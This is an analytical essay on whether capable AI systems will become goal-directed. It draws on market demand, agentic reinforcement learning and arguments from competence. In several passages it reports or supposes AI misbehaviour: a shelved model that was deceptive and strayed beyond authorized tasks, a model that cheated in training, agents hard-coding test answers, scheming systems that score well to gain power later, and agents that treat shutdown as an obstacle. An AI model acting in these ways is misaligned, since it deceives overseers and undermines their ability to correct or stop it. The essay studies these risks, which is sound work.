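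The buyer chooses the second version. The third saves more on orders, but the trouble it causes cancels the gain. The first would be best for everyone as a whole, but the buyer doesn't bear the burden on others, such as suppliers who have to deal with floods of automated requests. Grace concludes more generally that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, and that there is no reason to think it will produce a very high degree of it.

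As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. In the world she describes, an AI system that works for Walmart makes strategic plans and forecasts the market but doesn't invent a technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way.

Her argument depends on buyers being able to see how much harm a system could do. Customers will soon abandon a system that orders the wrong parts every week, but one that works perfectly for three years before doing something disastrous will look like a good purchase until then. A system that hides its mistakes will also look better than it is. Even buyers who understand the danger may accept it. If each of ten competing companies would bear only a small part of the damage from an accident, each could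 find the riskier system worth buying. Carlsmith likewise expects some developers and users to be less cautious than others.

Given Grace's point, demand gives us good reason to expect systems that finish tasks without much help, but less reason to expect systems with aims that go beyond the task, since buyers don't need those aims to get the work done.

### Building something else

The claim that developers will build agents because customers want them could become false next year. Customers could lose interest, insurers could refuse to cover agents, a legislature could make agents' owners pay for all the damage the agents do, or engineers could find another way to provide the same benefits. One company's decision to give up agents is rarely enough, because its customers can buy them elsewhere.

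The most developed attempt at an alternative to agents is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They observed that the leading companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents, and suggested building a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropists.

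Developers usually train chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a system goals that nobody specified, and proposes changing both. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding approval encourages answers that influence people.

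First, they would label the training data to separate claims from facts. If a newspaper writes that a bridge is safe, the system learns that the newspaper wrote this on a certain date, and assigns a probability to the bridge being safe. It can then treat statements about what people want or believe as evidence to explain, without adopting those wants or beliefs.

Second, training would never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. If a system announced that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Developers who rewarded the system for predictions that came true after publication would then be rewarding it for causing bank failures. The core of Scientist AI, called the Predictor, learns only to explain a fixed set of data, so training gives it no such reward. Bengio and colleagues call a system trained in this way "disinterested".

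A separate program, whose code people can inspect, decides what to do with the answers. Before it releases one, it asks the Predictor how likely the release is to cause harm. It holds the answer back if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the program withholds an answer and 2% if it releases it. The odds are then about 0.0101 and 0.0204, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the program stays silent.

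The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate questions. The proof assumes that very few possible Predictors do this, and training does not reward any of them for it.

That result applies to a design and covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors, people who misuse accurate predictions, or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper sets requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

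Scientist AI also faces an economic problem. Robert Wiblin writes in his introduction to an interview with Bengio that the biggest practical objection to it used to be that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one". Bengio now believes that developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero is working on ways to do this. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one arrangement in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor would forecast the consequences.

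This change of direction is evidence of how strong the demand is, because the people trying hardest to offer an alternative to agents have decided they need to offer agents too. If they succeed, AI systems will still plan and act, but their goals will come from code that people wrote and can read. The agency premise would then be true of weak goal-directedness (pursuing a given task within its limits) but might be false of anything stronger.

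### Agents on the market in late 2026

Carlsmith and Shah's claims about demand for agents were mostly predictions, but by 2026 agents were an ordinary product. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by academic researchers, documents 30 of them. Critics of AI companies also recognize this demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, explains that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

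Agents can also do longer jobs than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. It found that the best models could complete tasks of about 50 minutes with a 50% success rate, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review chaired by Bengio, uses a stricter standard. It found that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

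These figures measure what agents can do, which doesn't show that anyone is buying them. They matter to the economic argument because the labour an agent saves depends on how long it can work without help. A system that needs help every five minutes is hardly worth using, but one that works alone for a day saves a day's wages, less the cost of checking the result.

There is also pressure to limit AI agency. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from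 2027.

The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

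Both cases fit Grace's prediction better than they fit the hope that companies will stop building agents. In its draft, Microsoft asks for agents that stop when people tell them to, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that exceeds its instructions is both a worse product and a more dangerous one, so a company has commercial reasons to hold it back. But OpenAI could act only on problems its tests had found, and customers usually know even less. The AI Agent Index found that most developers of agents share little information about safety and evaluations, which makes it hard for buyers to pay extra for a safer agent.

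### What a sceptic can accept

The argument from demand easily passes the independence test if "goal-directed" is used in its weak sense. Someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely can still count products, compare prices and look at what companies do with their staff. Accepting this evidence doesn't require believing that any of these systems would resist being switched off, or knowing anything about AI risk.

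The argument from economic demand should be somewhat more convincing to someone who thinks agents are harmless than to someone who is worried about them. The first person has no reason to expect buyers to avoid agents. Someone who thinks agents are deadly has to explain why people will buy them anyway, and this gets harder as the danger becomes greater and more obvious. Hidden faults, competition and harms that fall on others are reasonable explanations, but each needs its own evidence.

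Carlsmith's wide sense of "incentive" means that sales figures need more careful interpretation. Sales of tables show that people want tables, but not that the tables are flammable, which depends on the wood. Similarly, sales of AI systems that finish long tasks are direct evidence for weak goal-directedness, because customers are paying for finished tasks. They are evidence for strong goal-directedness only if the available methods of building useful systems tend to produce it too. To check this, a sceptic would have to look at how developers train these systems.

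## Second support: training on long tasks

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then usually give it examples of good answers to imitate. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, developers score the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

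When developers trained early chatbots, each attempt was a single answer. Agentic training applies the same method to tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a program or researching a question on the web. Developers now reward the model for what it gets done as well as what it writes, and some people expect this to produce systems with goals.

### How agentic training works

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a program with a bug. The agent reads the error message, searches the code, edits a file and runs some tests. A test fails, so it edits the file again and submits the result. A script then runs a hidden set of tests and scores the program 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The whole attempt is called an episode.

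*TAPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, describes this as the typical arrangement: the agent gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it learns only whether it succeeded. Developers can also give smaller rewards for progress along the way. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, include both kinds in their general statement of the objective:

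J(θ) = E[Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_t)], summed over the steps t = 0 to T − 1 of an episode.

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, and R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t when the environment is in state s_t. E is the average over the episodes the network would produce. The discount γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at step 0. Training a chatbot on single answers is the special case in which the episode has one step.

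Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, with no discount and a single reward at the end. If that reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J(θ) is the agent's success rate.

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for raising J(θ), compares each attempt's score with a baseline such as the average score. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the same bug and succeeds twice, so its average score is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failed one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights.

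This method is crude because it gives every step in an attempt the same weight. An agent that opened the wrong file before fixing the bug becomes slightly more likely to open the wrong file next time. Over thousands of attempts such errors mostly cancel out, since the agent opens the wrong file at least as often in failed attempts.

Researchers who train agents on long tasks try to assign credit more precisely. Ren and colleagues train a critic to predict the final reward from each point in an episode, then credit each turn partly by how much it changes that prediction. If the agent finds the faulty function and its estimated chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7, that turn receives about 0.4 in credit.

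### Three systems with the same score

The argument is that if developers select systems for the outcomes those systems produce, they will get systems that have goals about outcomes.

Training on long tasks gives this inference some support. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent will succeed only 0.98^50, or about 36%, of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its success rate rises to 0.998^50, or about 90%. Training on long tasks therefore strongly favours whatever in the network helps it recover from mistakes. An agent that can recover from many different kinds of setback is goal-directed to some degree, because the outcome predicts its behaviour better than any list of its usual moves does.

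But the score records only how the attempt turned out. Very different systems could earn the same score in training and behave differently later:

| Training has produced | When the agent's usual testing tool is missing | When the job is over |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes that worked before | It keeps calling the missing tool, or gets stuck | It does whatever usually came next, such as stopping |
| Pursuit of the task within an episode | It finds another way to test the program | It has nothing left to pursue |
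| Goals that reach beyond the episode | It finds another way, if a good result serves its goals | It may go on acting, or prepare for later episodes |

The boundary between reflexes and pursuit is not sharp. An agent with separate reflexes for recovering from many kinds of trouble will look as though it is pursuing the task until it meets a new kind. Pursuing the task is weak goal-directedness, while strong goal-directedness requires goals that extend beyond the episode, along with other features such as resistance to correction.

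A good score is also poor evidence against such lasting goals, because a system that has them could behave in training exactly as its developers hoped. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes how a system could seek reward during an episode for the sake of something it wants afterwards. For example, it might want its designers to get raises and know that its high scores will help them. In the more worrying case, it expects that scoring well will give it, or other AI systems with similar values, more power later.

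### Shah's doubts in 2019

In the 2019 post that followed his critique of coherence arguments, Rohin Shah guessed that reinforcement learning was the approach most likely to take AI beyond human performance. The stated aim of reinforcement learning is to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward, which sounds a lot like searching for the best way to reach a goal. Mathematically, that total can cover all future time.

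Agents at the time did not fit this description. They repeated behaviour that had worked in the past and typically coped badly with situations unlike their training. Shah therefore saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn from them, where a system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn against people. A system that only repeats what has worked before could not have learned a betrayal that had never happened.

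Training was also episodic, so Shah expected agents to be goal-directed within an episode at most. He gave running a company as an example of a job with very long episodes. The usual method would be to let a system try many ways of being a chief executive, score each one and learn from the results. If each attempt took five years, a thousand attempts would take 5,000 years of company time. Training on parts of the job might be enough if the system could generalize from them to the whole, but Shah doubted it would. He concluded that an AI chief executive would probably need another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

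Language models have since weakened Shah's point about replayed behaviour. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text about programming and business, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error what a budget is. It can attempt unfamiliar tasks before agentic training starts, and that training gives it practice at finishing them. The chief-executive problem is also smaller now, because developers can train a model on shorter tasks and test whether the skill carries over to longer ones, which is the kind of generalization Shah thought unlikely.

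Shah later wrote that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very advanced AI than he had believed, and that this made him more inclined to expect powerful systems to be goal-directed. He still thought it was unclear whether the method leads to goal-directed systems.

His observation about episodes has held up better. Language-model agents also train in episodes. These episodes are longer, but the sum in the objective still stops at the last step.

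### When a planner is the cheapest option

Developers might train agents even for tasks that don't need them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls this the argument from "available techniques". Many useful tasks have too little data to train a separate system for each, so it may be better to build one system that can learn new tasks from very few examples. The best way to build it might be to train planners that broadly understand how the world works, perhaps in simulations with many agents, and then adapt them to particular tasks. In that case, a company that only wanted its invoices sorted would use a planner because it was the cheapest option.

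He also points out that a system trained on huge amounts of internet text is likely to learn about its own strategic situation.

Since Carlsmith wrote this in 2021, developers have taken a somewhat different route, first training models on text, which gave them a broad picture of the world, and then training them to act as agents. The economic pattern is still much as he imagined, since people use the same general models to translate letters and to run long programming jobs. The argument would lose force if small specialized models became cheaper for most work. It also tells us less about how models will behave than about what they can do, because a model that can plan for hours may do no planning when asked to translate a letter.

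### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, the target that trained systems optimize for, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward. He was writing mainly about methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a network's choices directly without using a model of the world to plan.

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the training algorithm strengthens those computations. Thoughts about the button played no part in earning the reward, so nothing would cause the algorithm to strengthen them. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then try to seize the button. He asks why we wouldn't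 equally expect the robot to put rubbish away in order to see the room's blue walls.

Turner thinks we can't conclude that systems seek reward just because training selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and the same reasoning would wrongly imply that most of us make that our main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If a robot earns its reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the building, a robot that heads for red things would score just as well.

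This undermines the inference from "the algorithm maximizes reward" to "the system wants reward", but it doesn't show that trained systems lack goals. Turner expects an intelligent rubbish robot to steer towards a future in which the rubbish has been put away. He even expects it to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about and leave rubbish on the floor. A robot that protects its aims in this way is doing much more than reacting by reflex. Turner is arguing about what trained systems will aim at, and he largely assumes that capable ones will aim at something.

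Some critics thought he had considered too few kinds of learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, cites Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The plausible cases are systems that plan. AlphaZero, which plays board games, searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, and it is rewarded for winning. Another reader suggested distinguishing the target of the training algorithm from the target of the trained policy. The algorithm raises expected reward, but the resulting network may aim at something else or at nothing. This distinction clears up much of the confusion, but it doesn't settle what each kind of system aims at.

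Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument. He had assumed that a system would acquire other aims before it knew about reward, much as children come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a pretrained model has read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may already have thoughts about earning reward, and training could strengthen them. Turner later acknowledged that he had not understood this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

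Turner also proposed a test in which a trained system repeatedly chooses between getting more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting more reward. He would concede if the system chose the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to interfere with the reward signal, provided nobody had trained or told it to seek reward. Ordinary cheating wouldn't count, because it doesn't show what the system cares about. A coding agent that writes the expected answers into a program, so that the program passes the tests without working, might care about its score, about passing tests, or about nothing if the trick is a reflex.

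### One goal or many motives

Pretraining also bears on whether a system has one goal or a mixture of motives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) discusses a common argument that training will make AI systems seek power. Developers train a model in many different environments, on tasks like writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with many of these tasks, the argument goes, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power and then treats the real world as one more task.

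Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers this a vague argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks it assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated than that. In pretraining, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing. He believes that later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model need not derive its methods from the intended result alone. On this view, an AI accountant might stop at a missing receipt because careful accountants do, without calculating that stopping serves some further end.

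One of his examples suggests that the reward alone may do little to determine what a model learns. When developers told a Claude model not to cheat but trained it where cheating was possible, it cheated and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. They fixed this by changing the instructions to invite cheating, so what the model learned from cheating depended on whether the instructions allowed it.

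Yudkowsky objected to Amodei's description. *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes his reply that a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a dangerous AI, is not "monomaniacally" focused on paperclips. The number of goals a system has is a poor measure of its danger. A system that wants staples as well as paperclips has at least as much use for steel as one that wants only paperclips, and more motives make it safer only if some of them give it a reason not to take the steel.

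Readers of Amodei's essay also argued about how trained models come to act. One thought that any system powerful enough to be really useful would tend to seek power, whatever its personality, which is a claim about competence more than about training. Another distinguished between reasoning from consequences and what he called shaped cognition. A programming agent that reasons from consequences works out what would make the software most likely to get written, and may find that taking over the world would help. An agent with shaped cognition can follow the same reasoning but doesn't act on it, because training has shaped it to write code.

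The same commenter pointed out that people do both. Getting to the moon requires reasoning from consequences, but experts in established fields often just see the right move. He thought current language models relied mainly on shaped cognition, though he would not want to risk building a very powerful system based on that argument.

Despite his objection, Amodei expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons. He thinks some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. He also accepts that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. He denies only that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles". In a later essay, he warned that serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow the biological risks he expected.

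Personas could supply the lasting goals that training on tasks does not directly select for. Characters in novels pursue revenge or power for decades, and Amodei thinks a model might adopt a power-hungry personality from fiction. If so, Amodei's account doesn't clearly weaken the agency premise, because it makes a single, simple goal less likely but adds another way for a model to acquire goals that outlast its task.

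### Evidence for the missing step

Someone who doubts that AI will be catastrophic can accept a full account of how agentic training works, because the objective is stated mathematically and researchers publish their methods and often their code. To that extent, the argument from training passes the independence test. But the fact that developers score a system on outcomes doesn't establish that the resulting system has goals.

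Definitions alone cannot close this gap. Zhang and colleagues define agentic reinforcement learning as training that "endows" language models "with autonomous agentic capabilities". This is a reasonable way to mark out a field of research, but citing the name or the definition as proof that training creates agents exposes the argument to the charge of circularity again. Calling a trained model a "reward maximizer" because of its training objective makes the same mistake.

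Filling in the missing step requires observations that distinguish between the possible results of training. Testers can take away an agent's usual tools or, as Turner suggests, create situations where doing the task and getting a high score require different actions. They can also cancel a job, or let it finish, and look for anything the agent does to keep pursuing it. These tests can fail, because a system that recognized one might hide its lasting goals.

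Before any such tests, the mechanics of training support some kinds of goal-directedness better than others. Fixed routines do poorly on varied tasks with many steps, because they fail as soon as something unexpected happens. That is a good reason to expect systems that pursue a task within an episode. How far they will respect the task's limits depends partly on what developers score. If a user cancels the job in some training episodes, and developers reward the agent for stopping, training will also strengthen the tendency to stop.

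The case for goals beyond the episode is much weaker. Nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the score, so training on tasks gives such goals no direct advantage. Training doesn't reliably remove them either, since a system that works hard now to achieve a later goal can score as well as one whose only goal is to finish the task.

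## Third support: inferring agency from competence

Some writers on AI risk think that a system that can finish long and unfamiliar tasks must already be steering towards outcomes, however its developers built it, so the details of markets and training matter less than they seem to. If they are right, anyone who expects AI systems to become very capable should also expect them to be goal-directed, and the agency premise needs no separate support.

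### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares made this case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Language models were then poor at large engineering projects and similar work, and they didn't seem to want anything. Some people asked when those who had predicted AI agents would admit they were wrong. Soares replied that the poor performance and the lack of wanting were "more-or-less the same fact", so both would disappear together.

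His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A long task in the real world meets surprises that nobody can list beforehand.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle, understand it, get round it and turn back towards the same target. If every obstacle sent it off after something new, it would rarely hit the target it started with.
3. A system that keeps turning back towards a target, whatever gets in the way, behaves as if it wants to reach that target.

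Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which means that a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The property comes in degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent moves has some of it.

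In his report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith describes a similar but more cautious idea, which he calls "byproducts of sophistication". Developers might train a system for something that doesn't look like agency, such as predicting text, and still get planning because sophisticated thinking tends to involve it. Carlsmith treats this as one of several possible routes to agency. Soares, by contrast, would find it contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting more things.

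Soares's second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that a system can become good at reaching a training target without wanting that target in particular. For example, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but they wanted good meals and admiring friends, and they went on to invent birth control. An AI system could likewise leave training with a mix of aims that only partly matched what its developers intended. If they then tried to shut it down, Soares writes, that would be "just another obstacle" to those aims.

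Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed both claims for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter on how AI systems learn to want. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

### How much the definition proves

If wanting means reliably reaching outcomes despite obstacles, then a system that reliably finishes long tasks full of obstacles wants things. Soares himself calls the connection "almost tautological". That is fine as long as we conclude no more than the definition supports. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can agree that a system that completes a difficult week of programming wants, in this sense, to finish. She has then accepted weak goal-directedness, the pursuit of a given task within its limits.

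She hasn't accepted that the system would protect itself. One commenter on the post showed why with an example. Someone repeatedly asks a language model for the best way to get X, given the latest obstacles, and connects its answers to machinery that carries them out. The whole arrangement reaches X despite the obstacles, so by definition it wants X. But the model would help just as readily with Y, and the commenter thought this was not the kind of wanting that arguments for AI risk depend on.

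A defender of the post answered that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be "super safe", but would still want things. In the defender's view, people should first agree that competence goes with wanting, and then argue about whether humans will be able to see and control what AI systems want. This is a fair defence of the post's title, but it leaves the question of whether AI systems are dangerous for later.

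The definition is also hard to state precisely. A system meets only a few obstacles in any actual run, so the definition has to cover what it would have done if it had met others. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it difficult to define goals in this way without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. For example, a ball released on the side of a valley reaches the bottom from many starting points and rolls round many stones, but few people would say that it wants to be there. We could exclude the ball by counting only obstacles that a system overcomes for the sake of its goal, but then the definition would be circular.

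The same problem came up in the 2026 exchange under Rohin Shah's post on coherence arguments. A commenter pointed out that if "coherence" means effectively bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness follows from it, but the derivation is "partly trivial and circular".

### Flexible systems without lasting goals

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on arguments for AI catastrophe, distinguishes competence from lasting goals, starting with the example of a laboratory rat. The rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the experimenter then increases the distance to six steps, the rat could take three steps and paw the air, or walk all the way to the lever. If we expect it to walk to the lever, we are treating it as having a goal.

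The essay describes such a goal as having two components, internal coherence and behavioural flexibility. A system is coherent if, in a given setting, its parts work towards one end, and flexible if it can get round obstacles to that end. A cactus is coherent but has little flexibility, since its spines help it survive but it grows them even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. The essay predicts that future AI systems will have both, because developers want assistants that work towards what the user asked for and cope when a tool is missing or the code won't run.

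Stories of AI takeover also require what the essay calls consequentialist planning. The system must have preferences about the state of the world after its training episode ends, keep them from one context to the next, and choose its actions to satisfy them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to make sure he gets to a meeting next Thursday. The assistant sets reminders and books the appointment at a sensible hour, so for now it is working towards an outcome several days away. In another conversation, it investigates a scientific question. It is flexible and competent in both cases but doesn't pursue any single outcome across them.

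The essay also reconstructs an argument by Yudkowsky against this picture. He argues that something in the system must consistently select good answers over bad ones, and that this selector must consider consequences beyond the present episode to do useful work. He also argues that a system that searches effectively for high-scoring results is approximately maximizing a utility function, with fixed preferences about the world.

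The reply is that a rule for choosing actions can stay fixed while the outcomes it favours change. A taxi driver may spend her whole career following the rule of taking passengers where they ask to go. She steers round roadworks to get each of them there, but has no lasting wish for anyone to be at the airport. If a passenger changes his mind halfway, she has no reason to resist, because following her rule now means turning round.

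This matters for Soares's remark about wrenches, because whether a shutdown is an obstacle depends on the target. Suppose an assistant is booking a conference hall. The website crashes, a card is declined and the first hall is full, and the assistant deals with each problem. Then the user calls the conference off. If the assistant is trying to do what the user wants, it has nothing left to do. If it is trying to get a hall booked, the user is now in the way. Both assistants would handle the first three problems equally well, so we can't tell from their competence which one we have.

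Soares could answer that his second claim covers this, since the system may want something its user never asked for. But then most of the danger comes from the second claim, which needs its own support because it does not follow from competence.

### Plans that the planner does not carry out

Yudkowsky had debated a similar question at the end of 2021, in online discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and then with Shah. Ngo suggested that people might benefit from powerful plans without a system that pursued them. An AI could state a plan and leave people to execute it, or its main aim could be to produce plans with certain properties, such as deferring to a human user.

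In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky held that any plan able to change the world has to come from a process that forecasts events, considers obstacles and searches for ways around them. Without such a process, the plan would quickly go wrong, and long lists of shallow rules would probably never be enough. Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require this sort of reasoning.

Yudkowsky argues that leaving the execution to people helps little. If an AI's plan is powerful enough to save the world and too complicated for anyone to check, people who follow it could destroy the world instead. He asked people to imagine concrete examples, such as megabytes of instructions for building microscopic machines, which no human could review. If the plans are too weak to save the world, the system is "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning it makes no difference to how things turn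 out.

This argument may justify fear of powerful planning, but it gives little support to the agency premise. A written plan doesn't resist correction, and people can decline to carry it out. If such plans are deadly when people use them, catastrophe could come without any goal-directed AI, so the argument bypasses the agency premise. It is also less alarming at moderate levels of ability. Shah pointed out that a stated plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it was leading. Asking AI systems only for plans might therefore keep people safe until the systems were considerably more intelligent.

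Another participant in the 2021 discussions tried to distinguish an "outcome pump", which reliably brings about some outcome, from a "consequentialist", which internally represents possible consequences and chooses its actions accordingly. He asked whether every outcome pump has to be a consequentialist, and mentioned fires and black holes as apparent exceptions. Yudkowsky told him to forget about consequentialists and think first about powerful outcome pumps, because people should understand "the work before understanding the engines".

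The advice suits a discussion of what powerful systems could do to the world, but whether a system protects itself also depends on its engine. A forest fire spreads reliably but doesn't plan for the fire brigade. To show that all very capable outcome pumps would make such plans, one has to say something about how they work.

Ngo also complained that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was too loosely defined to yield robust predictions, and he asked for examples of predictions made from it in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard because he considered his idea more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers used Newton's theory to find Neptune, but nobody expects them to find a planet with probability theory. But a useful tool for thinking about agents isn't enough to show which AI systems will turn out to be the dangerous kind of agent.

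### Coherence as a pressure

A competent system might start with weak goals and acquire stronger ones as it removes its own inconsistencies. Grace argued in 2021 that coherence puts this kind of pressure on systems that already have preferences. She accepted Shah's observation that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denied that this makes every system coherent, because coherence depends on what a system actually prefers as well as on what it does.

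Her example is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then accepts an upgrade to 7 dollars that adds morning classes, and finally a discount of 1 dollar for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays 6 dollars a week and can't attend the classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep his money, but weighs these aims differently at each step, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could still invent a taste that explains all three choices.

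According to Grace, such waste could lead the system to correct itself, its makers to correct it, or more coherent systems to outcompete it. She expects the corrected system to resemble the old one with fewer internal conflicts. If it used to value a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. It is unlikely to develop a desire to ride dolphins, or to twitch in some exact sequence. But it pushes harder towards what it wants, because it no longer undoes its own work the way a company does when it gets a new chief executive with different plans every week.

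This argument is better than one that treats coherence as proof of goal-directedness, and Grace is careful about its limits. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system without anything like preferences may have nothing to correct. Correcting waste also affects some features of strong goal-directedness more than others. The gym assistant would become more consistent, but this would not make it care about its user's fitness in ten years or stop obeying him when he cancels the membership.

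Other philosophers doubt that avoiding waste requires a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on work by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales to argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Thornley disputes the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses. He concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

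Suppose a collector owns a violin. She would rather have it than the same violin with a scratch, but has no preference between a certain painting and either violin. She swaps her violin for the painting, and later swaps the painting for the scratched violin. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now has a worse violin than she started with. Now suppose she adopts a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She can still take the painting, but she will then refuse the scratched violin, because she gave up the unscratched one. The rule protects her from this kind of loss, although no utility function represents her preferences. A utility function would have to give the painting the same number as each violin, so both violins would have the same number, but she prefers the unscratched one.

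Thornley has since proposed using such gaps to make AI systems safe to switch off. Developers would train an agent to have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, while still preferring to do its work well in the time it has. The agent could be very competent and still have no reason to use resources to delay the shutdown. It is an open question whether developers can train such an agent. But the proposal describes a coherent pattern of behaviour in which an agent is competent and does not protect itself, which is enough to show that competence does not by definition imply self-protection.

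In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximized expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building AI tools with preferences that are locally coherent but don't fit a single utility function. They also recommend studying the mechanisms inside AI systems and the economic forces that act on them, because expected utility theory is little help in predicting how the systems will behave.

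### A general habit of overcoming obstacles

We can answer most of these objections by reading Soares's argument as a claim about how skills spread, which needs no special definition of wanting. The mechanics of agentic training suggest that long and varied tasks favour a general habit of getting round setbacks. That habit applies to anything that blocks progress, whether a crashed server or a person with an off switch. Unless the system learns to treat people differently, it may treat them as one more problem to solve.

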